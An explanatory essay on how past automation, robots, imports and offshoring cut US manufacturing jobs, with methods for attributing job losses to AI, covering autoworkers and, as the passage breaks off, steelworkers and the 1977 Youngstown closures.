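# Earlier automation and offshoring in US manufacturing, and how to tell job losses caused by AI apart from them

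## What it means to lose a job to a technology

A worker can lose a job to a technology that takes over the work or, less visibly, when a better-equipped competitor wins the plant's customers or a new product makes the old one unnecessary. *New Perspectives on the Decline of US Manufacturing Employment* (Fort, Pierce and Schott, 2018) reports that manufacturing employment in the United States peaked in 1979, fell 12 percent by 2000 and then dropped another 25 percent by 2012. Workers who made cars, steel, tires and electronics lost jobs to machines, imports, plants in other places and weak demand, often to several of these at once, and economists have argued for decades over the share due to each. A similar dispute has now reached offices, where some employers give artificial intelligence as the reason for layoffs. In both disputes, people mean different things when they say that a job was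 lost to technology.

### The terms

Mechanization, the older process, replaces hand or animal work with a powered machine that a person still runs, as a driver runs a tractor. In ordinary speech, automation begins when the machine controls itself by following settings or a sequence that someone fixed in advance. Economists use the word more broadly. *Automation and New Tasks* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2019) defines it as technology that lets capital (machines and software) substitute for labor in a range of tasks, with examples from horse-powered reapers to industrial robots and AI. That definition suits a general theory but is awkward for comparing the older wave with the present one, so "automation" without a qualifier is best kept for machines and software that take over workers' tasks without learning.

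AI is software that learns from data instead of following rules a programmer wrote. The language models in wide use since late 2022 are one kind.

An industrial robot may or may not involve AI. The International Federation of Robotics, which compiles statistics on robot installations, uses an international standard quoted on its *industrial robots* page. The standard defines an industrial robot as an "automatically controlled, reprogrammable multipurpose manipulator, programmable in three or more axes". An arm that repeats the same weld all day meets that definition without learning anything. An arm with a camera and software that has learned from images how to find a loose part in a bin is both an industrial robot and an AI system. A job lost to the second arm could accurately be counted as lost to robots or to AI.

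Offshoring means moving work to another country, whether within the same company or to a supplier. Import competition means domestic producers lose sales to goods made abroad, whether or not any firm moved its own work. The same shipment can involve both, as when an American company closes a line and imports the product from its new plant in Mexico. The company has offshored the work, and its American rivals now compete with an import. But offshoring and import competition can have quite different effects on employment. Fort and colleagues cite a study of US manufacturers between 1997 and 2007 in which firms in industries with rising Chinese imports tended to shrink, while firms that increased their own purchases from China held steady or grew. Cheaper inputs let these firms cut prices and sell more.

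The effects of trade and technology on jobs are also hard to separate, because foreign competition can push a company to automate. Fort and colleagues retell the story of Marlin Steel, a small Baltimore maker of wire baskets for bagel shops. Its workers used 1950s equipment until Chinese competition pushed the company close to insolvency in 2001. The owner then began to automate, and revenue, staff and wages all rose. It is unclear whether to attribute the change in employment at Marlin to robots or to China. The same problem applies to any job losses at other American makers of wire goods, which now had to compete with both China and Marlin.

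### Whose loss, and how to count it

Employment statistics usually report net change, which can hide large gains and losses. Fort and colleagues found that, among American factories that operated throughout 2000 to 2012, those that grew added 3.6 million jobs and those that shrank lost 5.0 million. The gross loss was more than three times the net loss of 1.4 million. If a machinist loses a job at one plant while another plant a thousand miles away adds one, the gross figure includes that loss but the net figure cancels it out.

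A displaced worker is someone who loses an established job because a plant closes, a position is abolished or work runs short. An industry can shrink without displacing anyone if it stops replacing people who retire. It can also appear to shrink when it uses more workers from temporary-help agencies, because the statistics place them in the service sector. Measured manufacturing employment fell about 4 percent between 1989 and 2000, while factories took on roughly a million more of these workers. With them included, Houseman reports in *Understanding the Decline of U.S. Manufacturing Employment* (2018), manufacturing employment would have risen by 1.3 percent.

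A technology can also eliminate jobs by reducing hiring, without anyone being laid off. Raymond and Dillon (2026), in *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand*, studied GitHub Copilot, an AI tool that helps programmers write code, at 5,414 multinational firms. Because early adopters tend to differ from other firms, comparing the two groups directly would be misleading. Raymond and Dillon instead used the dates when each firm's existing software contract came up for review. Firms had set those dates before Copilot existed, and they found it easier to buy the tool during a review. Among firms that adopted Copilot because of a review, adoption had cut quarterly hiring of technical staff by 29 percent after a year. It had no measurable effect on separations, meaning layoffs and departures. The loss fell mainly on junior programmers who would otherwise have received an offer, and a survey of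 displaced workers would not count them.

Raymond and Dillon contrast research on earlier automation in the Netherlands, where it displaced workers already in their jobs, with research on Germany, where the adjustment to robots fell on young people entering the labor market.

### How a technology removes jobs

The most familiar channel is replacement of a task. Acemoglu and Restrepo treat production as a range of tasks, some done by labor and some by capital, and automation as a shift in the boundary between them. They call the direct result the displacement effect. It always lowers labor's share of the value that an industry produces, but it does not always lower the total paid to labor, because

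wage bill = value added × labor share.

Suppose a company produces $100 million of value and pays out 60 percent of it in wages. If automation raises value to $110 million but cuts labor's share to 50 percent, the wage bill falls from $60 million to $55 million. If value rises to $130 million instead, the wage bill grows to $65 million at the same 50 percent share. The wage bill combines employment and pay, so neither figure translates directly into a number of jobs. Acemoglu and Restrepo therefore conclude that the greater threat to workers comes from "so-so technologies", which are just cheap enough to replace people but save little. Their example is automated customer service.

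A technology can also eliminate jobs at firms that don't adopt it, when their competitors do. *Competing with Robots* (Acemoglu, Lelarge and Restrepo, 2020) followed 55,390 French manufacturers from 2010 to 2015, of which 598 bought robots. Employment at the robot buyers grew about 11 percent more than at comparable firms, or 5 percent more when larger firms were given more weight. But a 10-percentage-point rise in robot adoption among a firm's competitors was associated with a 2.5 percent fall in that firm's own employment. Across whole industries, a 20-percentage-point rise in adoption was associated with a 3.2 percent fall in employment. However, firms that were going to grow anyway may have been more likely to buy robots, and the industry figures leave out any jobs that cheaper goods create elsewhere in the economy.

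A plant may lose work to a newer plant owned by the same company. Fort and colleagues describe a medical manufacturer that tried to introduce computer-integrated production at an existing plant and gained nothing, because the workers there did not know how to use it well. The firm then opened a new plant with young employees, and output per worker rose so much that it painted the windows black to keep competitors from looking in. Between 1977 and 2012, plant closures, net of openings, within firms that stayed in business accounted for 63 percent of the fall in manufacturing employment, while plants that operated throughout accounted for only 12 percent. Imports can also close old plants, so these figures do not establish why the jobs were lost.

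Finally, a technology can reduce demand for the product itself. If a new tire lasts twice as long, drivers need half as many replacements. The plant then has less to make, even if the tire builders' tasks and output per worker stay the same.

### How it adds jobs

Automation that lowers costs can lower prices, and lower prices can raise sales. Whether employment rises depends on how strongly buyers respond. Bessen (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs*, writes the relationship as

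L = D(p) / A,

where L is employment in the industry, D(p) the quantity that customers buy at price p, and A output per worker. In a competitive market the price falls as A rises. If the price elasticity of demand (the percentage rise in sales for each 1 percent fall in price) is ε, a 1 percent gain in A changes employment by about ε − 1 percent. With an elasticity of 2, employment grows by 1 percent. With an elasticity of 0.5, it shrinks by half a percent.

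Employment in American cotton textiles grew and then shrank as workers became more productive. Output per worker rose nearly thirtyfold during the nineteenth century, but consumption of cotton cloth rose a hundredfold, so the mills kept hiring. Later, most people had the cloth they wanted, and further price cuts raised sales only a little. Broadwoven textile mills employed over 300,000 production workers in 1958 and 16,000 in 2011, though Bessen attributes part of that fall to trade. He finds the same rise and fall in steel and cars, at later dates. His model assumes that technology makes workers more productive without replacing them outright, which he argues is the usual case, and that competition forces firms to pass their savings on to customers. If firms keep the savings as profit, prices don't fall and demand doesn't grow in this way.

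Technology also creates new tasks, such as programming or maintaining the new equipment. Acemoglu and Restrepo call this the reinstatement effect. They estimate that between 1947 and 1987 displacement reduced US labor demand by 0.48 percent a year while reinstatement added 0.47 percent, so the two nearly offset each other. Between 1987 and 2017 displacement rose to 0.70 percent a year and reinstatement fell to 0.35 percent. They inferred these figures from changes in each industry's labor share that wages and capital costs could not explain, rather than by counting machines or new occupations. This method assumes competitive markets, so the estimates may include other influences on the labor share.

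Over long periods, the amount of new work is large. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) cites an estimate that about 60 percent of Americans employed in 2018 had job titles that did not exist in 1940. The paper also notes that payroll statistics record cuts at existing firms promptly but new activities late, because a founder may work alone for years before hiring anyone. An early count of a technology's effect will therefore tend to overstate the net loss. Firms that first became employers in 1978 or later held 42 percent of US payroll jobs by 1998, but it is much less certain how much of that growth had anything to do with automation. When Esposito and Zhang compare industries by their exposure to automation patents, the estimate for new firms in 1998 is smaller than its margin of error. A new job in another city, with different requirements, may also be of no use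 to the person who lost the old one.

### Three questions about the same job cut

People who ask why jobs disappeared may want to know the employer's stated reason, how the loss breaks down arithmetically, or what would have happened without the technology.

The employer's stated reason for cutting jobs is the easiest to find, but it can be wrong. *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (2026) describes "AI washing", in which executives blame AI for job cuts that come from cost-cutting, excess hiring during the pandemic or poor results. Sincere managers can be wrong too. A manager whose customers have left for a rival that uses robots will attribute the job cuts to a shortage of orders.

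An accounting split starts from the fact that employment equals output divided by output per worker. In growth rates:

change in employment ≈ change in output − change in output per worker.

This is true by definition, so anyone with the two series can split a fall in employment into a part that goes with lower output and a part that goes with higher productivity. Houseman gives several reasons not to call the productivity part "automation". Statistical agencies count a faster computer as more output even if building it takes just as many people. Sending low-paid work to an outside supplier raises output per worker in the plant that remains. Imports can raise it too. Her example is wooden bedroom and dining-room furniture, where most large American plants closed between 1997 and 2007. Of two very large plants that survived, one sold furniture for customers to assemble themselves, and the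 other turned out to be importing all its wooden furniture from China. When labor-intensive plants close and plants like these remain, measured productivity rises, so job losses that began with imports are counted in the productivity part.

The counterfactual effect is the difference between actual employment and what employment would have been without the cause in question. Most people mean this when they ask how many jobs were lost to automation. Nobody can observe it directly, so researchers have to estimate it from a comparison, as Raymond and Dillon did with their contract dates. Even a perfect comparison can leave more than one possible answer.

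### A plant with 1,000 workers

A hypothetical plant makes 100,000 units a year with 1,000 workers. New machines would cut the labor needed per unit by 30 percent. Cheap imports would cut the plant's sales by 40 percent.

| What happens | Workers left | Jobs lost |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1,000 | 0 |
| Automation alone | 700 | 300 |
| Imports alone | 600 | 400 |
| Both | 450 | 550 |

The losses from imports alone and automation alone add up to 700 jobs, but the plant loses only 550 when both happen. Of the 150-job difference, 120 are jobs that either cause would have eliminated, because imports eliminate 400 jobs and the machines would have eliminated 30 percent of those anyway. Automation saves the other 30 jobs. The automated plant is cheaper to run, so it keeps some customers who would otherwise have switched to imports, and it sells 64,300 units instead of 60,000.

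The number of jobs lost to automation depends on whether we count automation or imports first. If we count automation first, it eliminated 300 jobs and imports eliminated another 250. If we count imports first, they eliminated 400 and automation eliminated 150. The order doesn't have to be chronological. A union deciding whether to oppose automation when imports are already arriving should use the 150 figure, because that is how many jobs it could save.

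Averaging over the two orders attributes 225 lost jobs to automation, halfway between 300 and 150, and 325 to imports, halfway between 400 and 250. These add up to 550. The procedure comes from game theory, where it divides a group's winnings among the players. *A Practitioner's Note on the Shapley-Owen-Shorrocks Decomposition* (Audoly, McGee and colleagues, 2025) recommends it for economic questions in which causes interact. It is the only method that meets four conditions, including that the parts sum to the whole, that the order makes no difference and that a cause with no effect gets a zero. Those are good properties for a bookkeeping rule, but 225 is a convention for sharing out the overlap, and no decision about the plant would have saved exactly 225 jobs. The work also grows quickly, because adding a third cause, such as relocation, would require eight scenarios instead of four.

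The accounting split gives yet another figure. Output fell by 36 percent and output per worker rose by 43 percent, so a split calculated with logarithms attributes about 246 of the lost jobs to higher productivity and 304 to lower output. If the plant, like Marlin Steel, would never have automated without pressure from imports, then keeping the imports out would have saved all 550 jobs, and keeping the machines out would still have saved 150.

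The plant in the table is invented, so every number is known. At a real plant, people would see only the 1,000 and the 450, and researchers would have to estimate the rest. Raymond and Dillon's estimates vary widely even though their data are unusually good. Technical hiring at the firms in their sample fell from 55.3 to 39.2 people per firm per quarter between 2022 and 2024. GitHub Copilot accounts for 10 percent of that fall if they apply the average effect of reaching a contract review to every firm, 19 percent if they count only the adopters whom a review prompted to buy, and 51 percent if they assume that every adopter cut hiring as sharply as those firms did. Their method cannot divide the remainder among higher interest rates, the correction of pandemic overhiring, changes in the tax treatment of software research, and AI that affected hiring in other ways.

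## Autoworkers: transfer machines, robots and moving plants

### The first automation debate

Americans first argued about "automation" under that name after the Second World War, largely over how car engines were made. An engine block is a heavy iron casting that needs many flat faces and precisely placed holes. In older plants, workers lifted each block into a machine tool, ran the tool, took the block out and passed it on. A transfer machine joins dozens of these tools into one line that clamps the block, drills or mills it and moves it to the next station. Ford built its Cleveland engine plant, which opened in 1951, around transfer machines. A company spokesman said labor savings would repay the whole cost of the modernization there within a year.

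Walter Reuther, president of both the United Auto Workers and the Congress of Industrial Organizations, testified before Congress about automation in October 1955. Time's *AUTOMATION* reported his example of an engine-block line where 41 workers did a job that had once required 117. He expected electronic controls to run entire plants and offices one day and warned of mass unemployment if the government failed to plan for the change.

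Time's *AUTOMATION* also carried a reply from the steel executive Benjamin Fairless. He said a 1955 car built with the tools of 1908 would cost well over $65,000, and asked how many jobs Detroit would have at that price. In Bessen's formula, employment equals sales divided by output per worker. Reuther was arguing about output per worker, since he counted the workers needed for a given number of engines, while Fairless was arguing about sales. But Fairless's comparison covers nearly fifty years in which the car went from a luxury to a household good, so it is a poor guide to how many more cars a further price cut would have sold in 1955.

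The congressional subcommittee sat for nine days and heard witnesses including a Ford vice president, the head of Studebaker-Packard and Reuther. According to the Joint Committee on the Economic Report's *Automation and Technological Change* (1955), no witness opposed automation. The subcommittee's members expected garages, filling stations and dealerships to offset many of the jobs lost in car factories. They worried more about particular towns and about middle-aged workers whose skills had become obsolete, and they mentioned a claim that automation in Detroit meant unemployment in South Bend, Indiana, where Studebaker built its cars. They proposed no broad legislation, but they wanted employers to charge the cost of retraining and displacement against the savings from new machines. They also noted that the economy was booming and that a recession could make the adjustment much more painful.

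By then the union had won a form of protection that did not depend on why a worker was laid off. In June 1955, Time's *AUTOS* (1955) described Ford and the union as close to a strike over a guaranteed annual wage. They settled on supplemental unemployment benefits. Ford paid five cents into a fund for each hour worked, and the fund topped up state unemployment pay to 60 or 65 percent of a worker's take-home pay for up to 26 weeks. The benefits suited an industry that laid workers off during slumps and model changeovers and then called them back, but they did much less for workers whose jobs were gone for good.

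### Auto employment from 1955 to 1985

The table gives rounded payroll figures from the Bureau of Labor Statistics alongside American production of cars and trucks.

| Year | Auto workers | Vehicles built | Vehicles per worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1955 | 890,000 | 9.2 million | 10 |
| 1958 | 610,000 | 5.1 million | 8 |
| 1965 | 840,000 | 11.1 million | 13 |
| 1978 | 1,000,000 | 12.9 million | 13 |
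| 1982 | 700,000 | 7.0 million | 10 |
| 1985 | 880,000 | 11.7 million | 13 |

The recession the subcommittee had worried about began in 1957. By 1958 the industry had lost nearly a third of its jobs, but production had fallen even further, so lower output accounts for the whole loss in an accounting split. By 1965, each worker was producing about 28 percent more vehicles than in 1955, but sales had grown by about 21 percent, so employment was only 5 or 6 percent lower. Reuther was right that each engine would need far less labor, but the mass unemployment he feared did not happen.

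Vehicles per worker then stopped rising, which is partly a flaw in the measure. A 1978 car contained much more than a 1955 car, including emission controls and often air conditioning, and the ratio doesn't account for hours worked or imported parts.

The national totals also don't show what happened in Detroit. Employment at Ford's River Rouge complex, just outside the city, fell from about 85,000 in 1945 to about 30,000 in 1960. Ford had moved much of its engine work from the Rouge to newer plants in Cleveland and elsewhere. Rouge engine workers lost work to automation and relocation through the same investment, so it would be arbitrary to name only one as the cause.

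Public worry outlasted the 1958 recession because national unemployment stayed high for several years. In July 1964, senators took testimony on a proposed national commission on automation (U.S. Senate Subcommittee on Employment and Manpower, *Nation's Manpower Revolution*, 1964). Congress created the National Commission on Technology, Automation, and Economic Progress that summer, with Reuther among its members. In 1966 the commission concluded that technology eliminated particular people's jobs, but that unemployment had been high since the Korean War mainly because demand grew too slowly to keep up with productivity and a larger labor force. It recommended a minimum family income and public jobs for people who could not find other work. By then unemployment was below 4 percent, which supported the commission's diagnosis but made its recommendations much less urgent.

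### Robots, imports and the slump of 1979 to 1982

General Motors installed the first industrial robot, a Unimate, in 1961 at a plant in New Jersey. The two-ton arm lifted hot castings out of a die-casting machine, following steps stored on a magnetic drum. A transfer machine is built for one part, but an operator could reprogram a Unimate for a different job. Robots spread slowly. General Motors used them to weld car bodies at Lordstown, Ohio, from about 1970, but American industry still had only about 6,000 robots in 1982.

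Auto employment rose from about 630,000 in 1961 to a million in 1978 and then fell by 300,000 in four years. Robots can account for little of that fall. If all 6,000 robots had been in car plants and each had eliminated six jobs, which is near the top of later estimates, they would have accounted for 36,000 of the lost jobs.

Imports and the slump mattered much more. Americans bought 11.3 million new cars in 1978, including 2.0 million imports. In 1982 they bought 8.0 million, including 2.2 million imports, mostly Japanese. Sales of domestic cars therefore fell by 3.5 million, although imports rose by only 200,000. If imports had kept their 1978 share of the smaller 1982 market, domestic producers would have sold about 0.8 million more cars that year, a little over a fifth of the fall. If we instead apply the 1982 import share to the 1978 market, imports account for 1.1 million, or just under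 a third. As with the hypothetical plant, the split depends on which change we count first, but the shrinking market accounts for at least two-thirds of the fall either way. This arithmetic can't fully separate the two causes, because the jump in gasoline prices in 1979 both hurt car sales and made small Japanese cars more attractive.

By 1985 production had mostly recovered, but employment was still 120,000 below its 1978 level. General Motors was spending heavily on robots in these years, but they may not explain all the missing jobs. In 1984 General Motors and Toyota reopened a closed factory in Fremont, California, with many of its former workers, Toyota's methods and fairly modest automation. Researchers at MIT estimated that the plant needed 19 hours of labor to assemble a car, compared with 31 at a General Motors plant in Framingham, Massachusetts. A productivity gain of that size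 would count as automation in an accounting split, though most of it came from organizing the work differently.

### Plants on the move

In 1981 Japan agreed to limit its car exports to the United States to 1.68 million a year. Japanese companies could get around the limit by building cars in America, and exchange rates and political goodwill were among their other reasons for doing so. Honda began making cars in Marysville, Ohio, in 1982. Nissan opened a plant in Smyrna, Tennessee, in 1983, and Toyota opened one in Georgetown, Kentucky, in 1988. BMW followed in South Carolina and Mercedes in Alabama during the 1990s. Many of these plants were in places where unions were weak, and few were near a plant that had closed.

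By 2000, American auto employment had reached about 1.3 million, although this figure is not exactly comparable with the table because the Bureau of Labor Statistics had redefined the industry to include more parts makers. But General Motors' employment in Flint, Michigan, fell from about 80,000 in 1978 to fewer than 8,000 by 2010. Laid-off workers in Flint could benefit from the new jobs in Tennessee only if they moved there and were hired.

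Work also moved to Mexico, starting with labor-intensive parts. Workers still assemble wiring harnesses, the bundles of cable that run through a car, largely by hand because limp wires are hard for machines to handle. This work moved to places with cheaper labor, while body welding, which robots do well, mostly stayed near the assembly plants. A single American car company could therefore cut welders' jobs through automation and harness makers' jobs through offshoring in the same year. Mexican vehicle production also grew, from about 0.8 million in 1990 to 1.9 million in 2000 and about 4 million in 2019.

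American auto employment fell to just under a million in 2007 and about 660,000 in 2009, during the financial crisis, before returning to about a million by 2019. The fall between 2000 and 2007 came without a deep national recession. Over those years, plants used more robots, more parts came from Mexico, and the Detroit companies lost sales to imports and to foreign-owned plants in the United States. National employment totals don't show how much of the fall was due to each of these causes.

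### How the robot study works

In *Robots and Jobs*, Acemoglu and Restrepo (2020) tried to separate the effect of robots on employment from other causes by comparing places. If robots eliminate jobs, employment should have grown more slowly in areas that specialized in robot-using industries than in similar areas that did not. They divided the continental United States into 722 commuting zones, which are groups of counties that share a labor market, and measured changes from 1990 to 2007, ending there to keep the financial crisis out of the results.

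They needed a measure of each zone's exposure to robots, since nobody had counted the robots zone by zone. The International Federation of Robotics did have counts by country and industry, from surveys of suppliers. Acemoglu and Restrepo used 19 industries, 13 of them in manufacturing, and calculated for each one

adjusted penetration = (robots added, 1993–2007) / (workers in 1990) − (output growth) × (robots in 1993) / (workers in 1990).

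The subtraction removes the robots that an industry would have bought simply to keep pace with its own growth. It makes little difference, because most industries had few robots in 1993. They then added up across industries:

exposure of a zone = sum of (industry's share of the zone's jobs in 1970) × (industry's adjusted penetration).

They used employment shares from 1970 because those predate nearly all robots, so robots could not have influenced them.

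Suppose that in 1970 a zone had 10 percent of its workers in car making, 5 percent in metal products and the rest in shops, schools and other workplaces that never bought robots. If car makers added 50 robots per thousand workers and metal-products firms added 10, then

exposure = 0.10 × 50 + 0.05 × 10 = 5.5 robots per thousand workers.

These numbers are invented, but the result, 5.5, is within the range of 5 to 10 that Acemoglu and Restrepo report for the most exposed parts of the Rust Belt and Texas. Car making accounts for 5.0 of it. The calculation assumes that a car plant in this zone adopted robots at the same rate as car plants elsewhere. As a partial check, Acemoglu and Restrepo found more companies that install and program robots in the zones with higher exposure.

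### Why they used European robots

American robot purchases alone would be a poor measure of technological progress. A company might buy robots because a union has pushed up wages, or delay buying them because its local economy is in recession. Higher wages or a recession could also change employment directly, so a simple comparison of robot purchases and employment would confuse their effects with those of the robots.

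Acemoglu and Restrepo therefore calculated robot penetration from adoption in Denmark, Finland, France, Italy and Sweden, which were ahead of the United States in robotics. A labor dispute in Michigan should not affect how many robots French car makers buy. If the same industries adopted robots on both continents, it was probably because robots had become better at those industries' tasks. European adoption serves as an instrument, a variable that predicts American robot use but should have no other connection with American jobs. The main measure leaves out Germany, which was so far ahead that its pattern of adoption might be a bad guide to the American one.

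The choice was also practical, because the federation has no industry breakdown for the United States before 2004, while several European countries have one from 1993 or soon after. The American exposure measure in the main estimates uses changes from 2004 to 2007, scaled up to represent fourteen years.

The instrument fails if something else hit the same industries in Europe and America at the same time. Korean and Japanese competition, for example, could have pushed car makers on both continents to automate while also taking their customers. Acemoglu and Restrepo report similar results whether they control for exports from Germany, Japan and South Korea or for imports from Mexico.

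### What they found

Each additional robot per thousand workers of exposure, as measured with European data, was associated with a fall of 0.45 percentage points in the share of a zone's population in private employment, relative to other zones. The invented zone above, with an exposure of 5.5, would therefore lose about 2.5 percentage points (0.45 × 5.5). If it had 200,000 people, that would mean about 5,000 fewer jobs than in a similar zone with no exposure. Acemoglu and Restrepo put Detroit's exposure about nine robots per thousand workers above that of West Palm Beach, Florida, which implies that Detroit's employment share fell by about four percentage points more.

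They used European robot adoption to predict American adoption, then estimated the effect of the predicted part. By this estimate, one more American robot per thousand workers lowered a zone's employment rate by 0.39 percentage points and its wages by 0.77 percent. The employment effect equals about six jobs lost per robot. A little over a third of the local job losses were in manufacturing. The rest were mostly in businesses such as shops and construction firms, which lose customers when factory workers lose income. About three-quarters of the people who were no longer working had left the labor force, so the unemployment rate would not reflect most of the job losses.

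The zone comparison alone cannot give a national figure, because it misses any gains the zones share. Robots in Michigan make cars cheaper for people in Florida, who then have more to spend, and robot owners everywhere receive some of the profit. Acemoglu and Restrepo estimated these gains with a model in which robots cut production costs by 30 percent and each robot does the work of three people in the tasks it takes over. They concluded that one more robot per thousand workers lowers the national employment rate by 0.2 percentage points and wages by 0.42 percent. The fall in employment equals about 3.3 jobs lost per robot, or 400,000 jobs for the robots added between 1993 and 2007.

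Most people quote the national number, but it is less secure than the local one and depends heavily on assumptions. *Robots and Jobs* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2017), an earlier draft, gave a range of 3 to 5.6 jobs lost per robot, depending partly on whether losses in local shops and services also counted as national losses.

### Were these places already in decline?

The most obvious problem with any such comparison is that areas using robots may have already been declining. Acemoglu and Restrepo checked whether exposure to robots after 1993 predicted employment changes between 1970 and 1990, before most of the robots arrived. In their main specification, the estimate was 0.006 percentage points, practically zero, with a standard error of 0.07.

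The check is less reassuring when zones are weighted equally instead of by population. The pre-1990 estimate is then −0.22, about two-fifths of the later effect measured the same way. Its standard error is 0.15, so it could easily be due to chance, and controlling for each zone's earlier employment change leaves the later effect about the same. Still, the evidence that exposed zones were doing fine before 1990 is stronger for large zones than for small ones.

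Imports from China don't seem to distort the estimated effect of robots on employment much. Within manufacturing, the industries that added the most robots tended to have slower growth in Chinese imports, and controlling for those imports and for routine office and factory work moved the estimate only from −0.43 to −0.45.

Robot exposure overlaps much more with Mexican imports than with Chinese imports, as the history of the car industry would suggest. In the 2017 draft, the correlations across zones were 0.43 for Mexico and 0.05 for China. Acemoglu and Restrepo included Mexican imports among the main controls in that draft, along with Chinese imports, offshoring and routine jobs, and the employment estimate changed by only about 2 percent. In the published version, the Mexican control appears only in a supplementary check. Neither test suggests that Mexican trade explains the result, though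 a measure of imports per worker can miss a plant that closed because its company planned to expand in Mexico later.

### How much of the result is about cars

The car industry's share of local employment accounts for 67 percent of the variation in robot exposure between zones. Acemoglu and Restrepo also calculate how much each industry contributes to their estimate, using a method developed by Goldsmith-Pinkham, Sorkin and Swift, and the car industry's weight is between 50 and 90 percent. The study therefore largely compares places that made cars with places that did not, over a period when American car makers had many problems unrelated to robots.

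Plant relocation is especially hard to separate from the effects of robots. With employment shares fixed at 1970, the area around Nissan's plant in Tennessee counts as barely exposed, even though the plant uses many robots. If car production moves from Michigan to Tennessee, employment falls in a zone with high measured exposure and rises in one with low measured exposure, and the difference shows up in the estimate as an effect of robots. Comparing zones only within the same state does not solve this, because Michigan's car towns would still lose more than the rest of Michigan. Acemoglu and Restrepo got similar results with 1990 employment shares, which reflect the first Japanese plants but not later ones.

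They also point out that the industries with the most robots increased their output, which would be odd if falling demand had caused the job losses. That is a good argument against a general collapse in demand for American-made cars, but it doesn't rule out relocation, since national output can grow while Flint loses its plants.

The strongest support for the study's finding is that the effect also appears outside the car industry. Acemoglu and Restrepo split robot exposure between cars and all other industries. The employment effect was −0.46 for cars and −0.37 for the rest, a difference well within the margin of error. Dropping the ten or so most exposed zones, including Detroit, made the overall estimate larger, at −0.57. The non-car estimate has a standard error of 0.12, so the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.14 to −0.60. That estimate deserves more weight than the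 headline figure when separating the effect of robots from what else happened to car towns.

Ordinary standard errors can also make the study's estimate look more certain than it is. The study has 722 zones, but zones with the same industries tend to rise and fall together, and all the differences in exposure come from 19 industries, one of which dominates. Studies of Chinese imports that use a similar method have the same problem. Acemoglu and Restrepo recalculated their standard errors with a procedure from Borusyak, Hull and Jaravel that allows for shared industry shocks, and found no systematic difference. This check addresses the estimate's precision, but it can't rule out an effect from the car industry's other troubles.

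The estimates also depend on the period studied. When they extended the data to 2014, the employment effect was about 40 percent smaller and the wage effect about 40 percent larger. They suggest that wages in the affected areas kept falling until employers began to hire some people back.

### Companies that buy robots usually grow

Studies of individual companies seem to contradict this. French manufacturers that bought robots between 2010 and 2015 grew faster than comparable firms. In Spanish data for 1990 to 2016, firms that bought robots increased their output by 20 to 25 percent within four years and their employment by about 10 percent, while firms without robots lost jobs.

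A company comparison can show how a robot buyer did relative to its rivals, and some of the buyer's growth may come at their expense, as the French data suggested. A commuting zone study covers jobs at both the buyers and their local rivals, as well as at the shops where their workers spend money, so it can show an area losing jobs even while its robot buyers hire.

Large companies are also far more likely to use robots. In the French data, Acemoglu and colleagues found robots at 12 of the 21 firms with more than 5,000 workers but at only 37 of the 34,280 firms with ten or fewer. Firms that bought robots accounted for about a fifth of all hours worked. Large firms have the money to buy robots and enough production to make full use of them, which adds to the earlier doubt about how much of their growth the robots caused. An executive may be right that the company automated and still added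 jobs, but that doesn't show what happened to employment across the industry.

### Germany had more robots and fewer displaced workers

Germany should have lost many jobs if robots always reduced employment as the American estimates suggest, because it had a large car industry and, in 2014, more than four times as many robots per worker as the United States. German economists applied a similar method to the years 1994 to 2014, using records that follow individual workers from one employer to the next. The American study used census data, which describe a place at different dates without following the same people.

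Regions of Germany with more exposure to robots lost roughly two manufacturing jobs per robot. But they gained enough service jobs to offset this, so total employment did not fall. People who already worked in manufacturing mostly kept their jobs, often by moving to different tasks at the same company, though some earned less than they otherwise would have. The manufacturing jobs disappeared mainly because companies hired fewer young people. Some young people went to university instead of starting factory apprenticeships.

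Several differences between the countries could explain this. German workers have elected councils with a say in layoffs, and their unions have often accepted lower raises in exchange for job security. German car makers were also increasing their exports during these years, so they could retrain a welder for other work in the same plant. In the United States, it was more common for a plant to close in one state and a new one to open elsewhere, so workers at the closed plant had no other job there to move to.

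The American estimate may also be too high. Detroit's car makers, unlike Germany's, were losing customers over the same period. If this caused some of the job losses in American car towns, a study of Germany would not find the same effect, however many robots Germany installed. The American estimate for industries other than cars suggests that this is not the whole explanation, but comparing two countries that differ in all these ways cannot show how much each difference contributed.

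## Steelworkers: minimills, imports and mill closures

Steelworkers often lost their jobs to equipment that another company had installed elsewhere, whereas car companies installed robots in their own plants. American steelmakers employed about 500,000 people in 1972 and 100,000 in 2002. *Reallocation and Technology* (Collard-Wexler and De Loecker, 2015) traces much of the industry's productivity growth to the minimill, a smaller kind of plant that melts scrap. Imports also took customers from the older mills during those years, and economists still disagree about how much of the job loss imports caused.

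### Two ways to make steel

An integrated mill makes steel from iron ore. Workers bake coal into coke, then load the coke, ore and limestone into a blast furnace, which produces molten pig iron and a waste called slag. A second furnace uses oxygen to burn carbon out of the pig iron, which turns it into steel. Rolling mills then shape the steel into sheet, bars, wire or pipe.

A minimill melts scrap such as old rails, appliances and construction steel in an electric arc furnace, sometimes with some purchased iron, and shapes the steel in a rolling mill. It needs fewer hours of labor per ton than an integrated mill because the ore was already turned into iron, often decades earlier. The minimill therefore has no coke ovens or blast furnaces and needs no crews to run and repair them. It can also make money at a much smaller size. In the data that Collard-Wexler and De Loecker used, the average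 integrated plant had about 3,060 workers and the average minimill had about 630.

Integrated mills were cutting labor too. The basic oxygen furnace, which uses a jet of pure oxygen to turn pig iron into steel, works about 15 times faster than the open-hearth furnace it replaced, according to Northern Virginia Community College's *Industries and Services*. A mill could make the same tonnage with fewer furnaces and crews. Continuous casting turned liquid steel directly into slabs, so workers no longer had to pour it into molds, wait for it to harden into ingots, reheat the ingots and roll them. *Trade Protection and Industrial Revitalization* (Blecker, Lee and Scott, 1993) reports that the share of American steel made by continuous casting more than tripled in the 1980s.

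NPR's *Productivity advances increase profits, kill jobs* (2010) reports that making a ton of steel took an average of nearly 15 hours of labor in the 1950s and around two by 2010. The average fell both because integrated mills improved and because minimills took over more of the production.

### Youngstown

On Monday, September 19, 1977, Youngstown Sheet and Tube announced that it would concentrate production at its Indiana Harbor Works near Chicago and cut about 5,000 jobs at its Campbell Works. People in Youngstown, Ohio, still call the day Black Monday. The area had not lost a major steel producer before, and the previous Friday a speaker at a local Kiwanis Club lunch had given an encouraging view of the economy there. Bob on Books' *Growing Up in Working Class Youngstown* (2017) quotes the company's statement. Lawyers, Guns & Money's *This Day in Labor History* (2015) puts the number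 laid off at about 4,100.

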